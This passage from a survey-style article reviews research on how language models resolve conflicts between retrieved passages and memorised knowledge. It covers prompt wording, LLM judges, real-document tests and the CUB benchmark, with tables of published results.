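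Repeating one passage more than doubled the share of errors in which the model gave only that passage's answer. Total errors fell, so the number of such answers rose by less than the share did. Adding a rationale barely changed the share. When the prompt supplied one contradicting passage and also asked for the model's own answer, repetition raised the corresponding share from 32.0% to 45.7%.

A search system can create this repetition by accident. If it retrieves five copies of the same news story and one correction, the story gets five times the space, though the extra copies add no evidence. Removing duplicates would make sense when the model is supposed to weigh its sources. Deliberate repetition is more suitable when the developer has already chosen the source.

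### When a language model marks the answers

Many experiments use a language model to judge free-text answers, because checking thousands by hand is slow. The judge usually gets the expected answer and decides whether the output matches it. The expected answer may be false, so judging can also involve a context–memory conflict.

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of people on 50 answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If *A* is the observed share of agreement and *C* is the share expected by chance, then

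κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

The average kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person, and 0.90 between two people. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common, GPT-4o and a person would disagree on about five of 50 examples, and two people would disagree on two or three. With so few examples, the difference could be partly chance, although Sun and colleagues call it significant.

In one disagreement, the question asked whether someone can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the expected answer was yes. The passage recommended absurd treatments, including sandpaper and motor oil, and the model's output repeated them. GPT-4o acknowledged that the output said home treatment was possible, but marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The output deserved to fail as advice, but it correctly reported what the passage recommended.

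The better a prompt works, the more a judge with this bias underrates it. If a new wording makes a model follow ten more false passages, but the judge rejects three of those answers because they are false, the measured gain is seven. The undercount would probably be greatest for implausible passages, so the bias could also create a false difference between types of conflict.

Sun and colleagues argue that stronger models may be even more biased as judges, citing GPT-5.2's steep fall in the memory-only task. That fall suggests the opposite, because GPT-5.2 failed by following the passage too much, while a biased judge follows its memory too much. The 31-point gap in the passage-only task supports their argument better, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

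They avoided the problem in their main experiments by using multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark, and ConFiQA avoids it by searching the output for names. Neither method requires knowing whether the passage is true. But a name search can still reject a faithful answer that adds the memorised name as a correction, and multiple choice doesn't show what a model would write without options to choose from. For longer outputs, people need to check a sample of answers that includes some based on false passages, because a judge that agrees with them on true passages may still mark faithful answers to false ones as wrong.

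## Conflicts found in real documents

Researchers or language models created nearly all the conflicts described so far by making true statements false. In ordinary use, a conflict often arises because the model's memory is outdated or mistaken and a search finds a document with the right answer. Tests on real documents suggest that models rarely keep their wrong answer then. They also suggest that the large gains from rewording a prompt on one-sentence falsehoods poorly predict the gains on real documents.

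### How an edited passage differs from a real one

Entity substitution changes a name but not the details around it, so the Bosco passage still credits the singer with Lady Gaga's album. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives a stranger example from the 2021 experiments. The question is whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and the edited passage has the British fashion designer Mary Quant guarding them with the keys to the kingdom. In a later method, a language model writes the whole false passage, which makes the text coherent but not necessarily believable. One such passage says that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website.

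Kortukov and colleagues used unedited passages instead. For example, a model answered "malaria" when asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The passage, which is internally consistent and correct, says that Tesla returned to his birthplace that year, caught cholera and spent nine months in bed.

The 2023 experiments kept only questions the model could already answer correctly, so a model that ignored an edited passage and answered from memory was still right. In the Tesla example, a model that ignores the passage is wrong, and the answer faithful to the passage is also the factually correct one.

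Passages found by a search engine are also messier than edited ones. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* using DRUID, a set of 5,490 pairs of claims and evidence. They took 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had assessed, searched for each on Google and Bing, used a ranking model to pick the most relevant paragraphs, and added the fact-checker's own summary. Paid annotators then judged whether each piece of evidence supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle it.

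About half of the evidence in DRUID was insufficient or took no clear stance. Synthetic passages don't have this problem because they are written to contain an answer. The evidence in CounterFact, a set of mostly false facts used in knowledge editing, is very short and often repeats the claim word for word. DRUID's evidence is much longer, contains more hedging, and more often leaves out names that appear in the claim.

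### Giving a model the document that corrects it

Kortukov and colleagues built their conflicts in three stages.

1. The model answers every question in an existing dataset without a passage.
2. Software discards the questions that the model answered correctly. It also discards wrong answers that don't contradict the passage, such as ones that are merely too broad.
3. The model answers the remaining questions again, this time with the original passage, which always contains the right answer.

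The new answers fall into three groups: the model kept its wrong answer, corrected it, or replaced it with a different wrong answer. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat, the small Meta model from the 2023 experiments, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The NewsQA dataset contains questions about news articles, SearchQA supplies text from a search engine, and HotpotQA contains questions that combine several facts.

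| Dataset | Llama-2: kept | Llama-2: corrected | Llama-2: other wrong | GPT-3.5: kept | GPT-3.5: corrected | GPT-3.5: other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 79.6% | 19.0% | 1.7% | 84.0% | 14.3% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 90.3% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 95.5% | 4.3% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 72.0% | 27.1% | 0.5% | 77.5% | 22.0% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 79.3% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 67.1% | 20.9% |
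| SearchQA | 2.2% | 61.5% | 36.3% | 5.4% | 72.2% | 22.4% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 79.6% | 19.0% | 1.3% | 87.0% | 11.7% |

Both models almost always abandoned their wrong answers. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 kept its wrong answer 1.4% of the time and gave the passage's answer 79.6% of the time, a memorization ratio of 1.7%. With edited passages and a plain prompt, its ratio on the same dataset was 44.6%.

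Real documents may explain only part of the difference. A model's wrong answers are often guesses, and a passage can presumably override a guess more easily than a fact that appeared thousands of times in the training data. Choosing questions that the model gets wrong therefore selects weak memories, while the 2023 filter selected stronger ones. Kortukov and colleagues didn't measure the strength of these memories, so their results can't separate the effect of weak memories from that of a coherent passage.

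The prompt was also better than the plain one from 2023. Kortukov and colleagues combined five ways of asking for a short answer with six ways of pointing to the passage, then used 3,000 training questions to pick the best of the 30 combinations for each dataset. For four of the six datasets, the best combination was an instruction to answer "with as few words as possible by extracting information directly from the context". This serves much the same purpose as the attributed and instruction-based prompts, with an added request for brevity. Kortukov and colleagues say that accuracy varied significantly with the wording, but they don't report scores for the other 29 prompts.

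The scoring also slightly undercounts kept answers, because it counts reworded versions of the earlier answer as "other wrong".

That group is much larger than the kept answers, but many of the answers in it aren't failures to use the passage. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of them from Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, on Natural Questions. Of these, 42 were in the wrong format and another 23 were correct, either because the question had more than one right answer or because the dataset's answer was wrong. In 12, the model misread a table.

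The results describe quite well what happens when a system finds the right document and asks a clear question about it, but they don't show that models will abandon well-established knowledge just because a document is genuine.

Kortukov and colleagues added eight ordinary solved examples, with true passages and true answers, to Mixtral's prompt. Averaged over the six datasets, corrected answers rose from 77.4% to 81.3%, but kept answers also rose, from 2.2% to 3.5%. In 2023, factual examples had likewise made text-davinci-003 give more memorised answers. Mixtral's overall accuracy still improved, perhaps because the examples fixed the format errors that made up much of the "other wrong" group.

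### When the document also mentions the wrong answer

Llama-2 was more likely to keep a wrong answer when that answer appeared somewhere in the passage. Across the six datasets, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. For example, when asked who the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show was, Llama-2 answered Beyoncé, and it kept that answer after reading a passage that names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest.

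Kortukov and colleagues call this tendency parametric bias. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 was 8.8 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer if the passage mentioned that answer. Based on the sizes of the two groups, the rates were roughly 9% with a mention and 0.6% without one. A mention therefore makes a large relative difference, but even with one, the model changed its answer more than nine times out of ten.

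The correlation doesn't prove that the mention causes the failure, because a passage that names several performers is harder to read than one that names only Coldplay, whatever the model remembers. Kortukov and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether it does. In the first, they masked the wrong answer wherever it appeared in the passage by replacing its first token with a space. In the second, they added the wrong answer after the passage, introduced by the words "Unrelated text". The table shows the effect on Llama-2.

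| Dataset | Extra kept answers when the passage mentions the wrong one | Kept, original passage | Kept, wrong answer masked | Kept, wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +8.8 points | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| SQuAD | +4.0 points | 0.4% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| NewsQA | +4.8 points | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| TriviaQA | +8.7 points | 3.4% | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| SearchQA | +6.6 points | 2.2% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
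| HotpotQA | +10.7 points | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.3% |

Masking the wrong answer in the passage made Llama-2 keep that answer less often on every dataset, but it didn't make the model more accurate. The share of corrected answers changed by between −0.6 and +0.3 points, so the model mostly swapped one wrong answer for another. If the wrong answer's appearance in the passage had been the only obstacle, masking it should have led the model to the right one. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that some of these passages are too hard for the model.

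Adding the wrong answer had a much larger effect, even though the added text was labeled as unrelated. But the experiment lacks an important control, a version that adds some *other* wrong name. The added text comes just before the question, and Liu and Chu found that models tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt, even when it is irrelevant. If "Unrelated text: Shakira" made the model answer Shakira almost as often, the effect would have little to do with memory. The experiment therefore shows that a stray name can mislead the model, but not how much stronger the effect is when the name is the answer the model already gives from memory.

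Larger models were also affected, but less. Adding the wrong answer increased the rate at which Llama-2-70B kept its answer by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 7.9 for the 7B model.

Real web pages often contain a model's outdated answer, since a page about the current holder of an office usually names previous ones. Kortukov and colleagues estimated how often this happens using questions whose answers change over time. The questions came from FreshQA, a regularly updated set that links each answer to a web page. The model's own answer appeared on the page for 23% to 34% of questions, depending on the model, and 44% to 62% of those answers were wrong. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives 10% to 21% of questions with its wrong answer on the page. A search system that passes on only the most relevant paragraph would include the wrong answer less often.

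### How common conflicts are and what makes a model use the evidence

Hagström and colleagues counted conflicts by asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge each claim without evidence, then comparing its judgment with what the evidence indicated. The model's judgment conflicted with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA, both synthetic datasets. In DRUID, it conflicted with 58.1% of the supporting evidence.

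Supporting evidence makes up a small part of what a search returns for these claims, although 58.1% is a majority. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later used 4,500 of the DRUID pairs, and only 726 (16%) had evidence supporting the claim. If 58.1% of those contradicted the model, these conflicts would make up about 9% of all the pairs. Refuting evidence, which is more than twice as common, would add some more.

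These rates may not apply to other uses of search. Fact-checkers had judged the claim false in 77% of the 4,500 pairs, and a model that tends to call such claims false will disagree with most evidence that supports them. Someone searching a company's records would encounter a very different mix of claims.

To measure how much the evidence influenced a model, Hagström and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers "True", "False" and "None" before and after the model saw it. If *P₀* is an answer's probability without the evidence and *P₁* its probability with it, the change is

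Δ = (*P₁* − *P₀*) / (1 − *P₀*) if the probability rises

Δ = (*P₁* − *P₀*) / *P₀* if it falls

Each change is therefore a fraction of the largest change possible. The overall score adds the change for the answer the evidence supports, subtracts the changes for the other two, and divides by three. Suppose refuting evidence raises "False" from 60% to 80% and lowers "True" from 30% to 15% and "None" from 10% to 5%. The three changes are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. A negative score means that the evidence pushed the model away from the answer it supports.

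Synthetic evidence exaggerated the results in both directions. The models used supporting evidence much more in CounterFact and ConflictQA than in DRUID. Refuting evidence in the synthetic datasets often moved the models in the wrong direction, which rarely happened with DRUID.

No single feature of the evidence predicted its influence well. Models used refuting evidence more when it came from a fact-checking site, possibly because fact-checkers discuss the claim directly and state their conclusion firmly. Llama used refuting evidence less when it was long. References to outside sources made little difference. Word overlap with the claim was the best predictor for supporting evidence in ConflictQA, but it had little relation to use in DRUID. These findings are correlations, and the features tend to occur together, so adding a firm conclusion to a passage wouldn't necessarily make a model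 follow it.

The strength of a model's memory also matters more in synthetic tests. Hagström and colleagues measured it by the probability the model assigned to its answer without a passage. In CounterFact, models tended to use contradicting statements less when their memory was stronger (a rank correlation of −0.44). With contradicting passages from Natural Questions, there was almost no relation (0.09).

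### Prompting on three kinds of evidence

CUB, the *Context Utilisation Benchmark*, comes closest to testing whether a prompt that works on artificial conflicts also works on real evidence. It applies seven techniques to 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, on CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID. Each dataset has correct, conflicting and irrelevant passages.

For the first two kinds of passage, a model scores a point if its answer begins with the same token as the passage's answer. For an irrelevant passage, it scores a point if its answer is the same as the one it gave without a passage.

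One technique Hagström and colleagues tested was prompting. They collected about 12 prompts for each dataset, half written by people and half by AI systems, mostly ChatGPT. They tried the prompts on 198 validation items, a third with each kind of passage, and chose the one with the highest average score for each combination of model and dataset. The default prompt was also a candidate, and it was chosen in 6 of the 33 combinations.

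The table gives the average gain of the chosen prompt over the default, calculated from the published scores of all 11 models.

| Dataset | Correct passage | Conflicting passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | +0.4 points | +50.6 points | −4.7 points |
| Natural Questions | +1.2 points | +0.3 points | +2.3 points |
| DRUID | −1.2 points | 0.0 points | +4.3 points |

Choosing a better prompt greatly increased the models' use of conflicting statements in CounterFact. GPT-4.1 mini went from following 2.6% of them to following all of them. On the other two datasets, the average gain was close to zero. (The figure for irrelevant DRUID passages rests on only about 17 items.)

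The default prompts explain part of the contrast. On CounterFact, the default gave most models only a statement such as "Fact: Thomas Ong is a citizen of Pakistan" and the start of a sentence to complete. The Natural Questions default already told models to answer based on the context, as the attributed prompt does, and included two solved examples. The DRUID default was similar. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that the weak default probably inflated the gains on CounterFact.

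On Natural Questions, GPT-4.1 with the default prompt scored 84.2% on correct passages but only 54.2% on conflicting ones. The prompt selected for it lowered the score on conflicting passages to 49.2% but raised the score on irrelevant passages from 52.2% to 56.0%. Because the selection method weighted all three kinds of passage equally, it could pick a prompt that made the model rely less on what it read. A developer who wanted only context faithfulness would use a different selection rule.

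The conflicting passages in Natural Questions are also artificial. Hagström and colleagues made them by substituting entities in real text, with a language model supplying most of the replacements. One passage gives the founding year of the Lupus Foundation of America as 1967 instead of 1977.

DRUID's evidence is genuine, but most of what CUB labels conflicting doesn't contradict the model's memory. CUB applies the label to any evidence that doesn't agree with the fact-checker's verdict, including evidence that fails to settle the claim. Such inconclusive evidence accounts for 2,077 of the 2,479 conflicting items (84%). The expected answer for these items is "None", so the score on them mainly measures abstention.

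Even the expected answer can be doubtful. One claim is that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. In the evidence, experts expect HPV-related cancers to become rarer as vaccinated people grow older. Qwen2.5-7B answered "False", which seems a fair reading, but the expected answer was "None".

Only 402 of the conflicting DRUID items clearly contradict the fact-checker's verdict by supporting or refuting the claim, and CUB doesn't report separate scores for them. We can therefore learn little from its results about whether prompting helps when a real document contradicts a memorised fact.

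### Whether the same techniques come out best

Four of the other techniques change how the model runs, and a fifth retrains it. PH3 switches off attention heads that seem to carry either memorised information or information from the passage. COIECD and ACD adjust the model's word probabilities by comparing its output with and without the passage. The table gives the average change on conflicting passages for the six models with scores for all of these techniques.

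| Technique | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +47.4 | +2.6 | −3.7 |
| PH3, memory heads off | +35.2 | −0.8 | +8.5 |
| Retraining | +25.3 | +0.8 | −19.6 |
| COIECD | −9.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| PH3, passage heads off | −19.1 | −9.3 | −0.7 |
| ACD | −34.5 | −4.3 | −2.7 |

The techniques rank differently on DRUID. Prompting comes first on CounterFact and Natural Questions but fifth of six on DRUID, and retraining drops from third to last. Some change is unsurprising, because the DRUID column measures abstention more than it measures whether a model follows a passage that contradicts it. Even so, a developer who chose a technique by its CounterFact score would have had little idea how well it would work on evidence from the web.

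The averages also combine opposite effects on different models. On conflicting DRUID items, the chosen prompt raised GPT-4.1's score by 13.7 points and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's by 7.1.

The seventh technique, which Hagström and colleagues call multi-agent, splits the task into several prompts. The model first judges whether the passage is relevant and, if not, answers from memory. Otherwise it answers from the passage, checks whether the answer reflects the passage, and revises it if necessary. This made all six models tested follow conflicting passages less often on Natural Questions, by 7.7 points on average.

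The relevance check is a likely cause. Models sometimes called a passage irrelevant because it contradicted their memory, despite instructions not to judge whether it was true. On CounterFact, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B recognised 99.2% of correct statements as relevant but only 10.7% of conflicting ones. The gap was much smaller on Natural Questions, at 80.7% against 76.1%, perhaps because its fuller passages make it easier to see that a false statement is still about the question.

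### Rewordings with and without a test

A limited search found no reported scores on natural conflicts for either the narrator wording or counterfactual demonstrations. CUB's prompts could include something similar, but the paper identifies them only by number, and their wordings are in its code repository.

| Rewording | Closest test with unedited documents |
|---|---|
| Attributed or instruction-based prompt | Kortukov and colleagues compared 30 similar wordings but published no separate scores. |
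| Ordinary solved examples | Kortukov and colleagues found more corrected answers and slightly more kept ones with Mixtral. |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | None found. |
| Opinion-based prompt | None found on conflicts. |
| Conflict warning or source-priority rule | The main tests used passages written or edited for the experiment. |
| Reasoning before answering | CUB's multi-agent method, on DRUID evidence that mostly doesn't settle the claim. |

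Several tests are less realistic than they sound. Bi and colleagues describe ConFiQA as simulating real-world retrieval, and FutureBench covers real news events, but language models wrote the passages in both. *FaithfulRAG* uses questions from SQuAD and MuSiQue, but in versions with contradictory facts deliberately written into the passages.

The narrator version in Foo and colleagues' chatbot experiment is closer to a real application. It tells the chatbot to treat the supplied facts as someone's beliefs, cite at most one of them by number, and, if none is relevant, say that it doesn't know. But the supplied text never contained the answer, so it couldn't conflict with the model's memory.

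Building a suitable test no longer requires editing passages. *ParamMute* (2025) sorts existing question-answering items by whether the model's own answer contradicts the passage, and uses the contradictory ones for evaluation. Language models do the sorting, and human annotators who checked it found 89.4% agreement on HotpotQA. Evaluations of this kind are a good place to start looking for results on the 2023 templates. Researchers running a new one could give each item to the model with the attributed prompt, the narrator wording and counterfactual demonstrations.

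Such a test should separate items by whether the passage or the model's memory is right, and by how consistently the model gives its memorised answer. Otherwise, a prompt could seem to overcome memory when it had only replaced weak guesses. The test should also record whether the memorised answer appears in the passage. If the passage names both Beyoncé and Coldplay, a model told to answer from it could follow the instruction and still give its memorised answer, Beyoncé.
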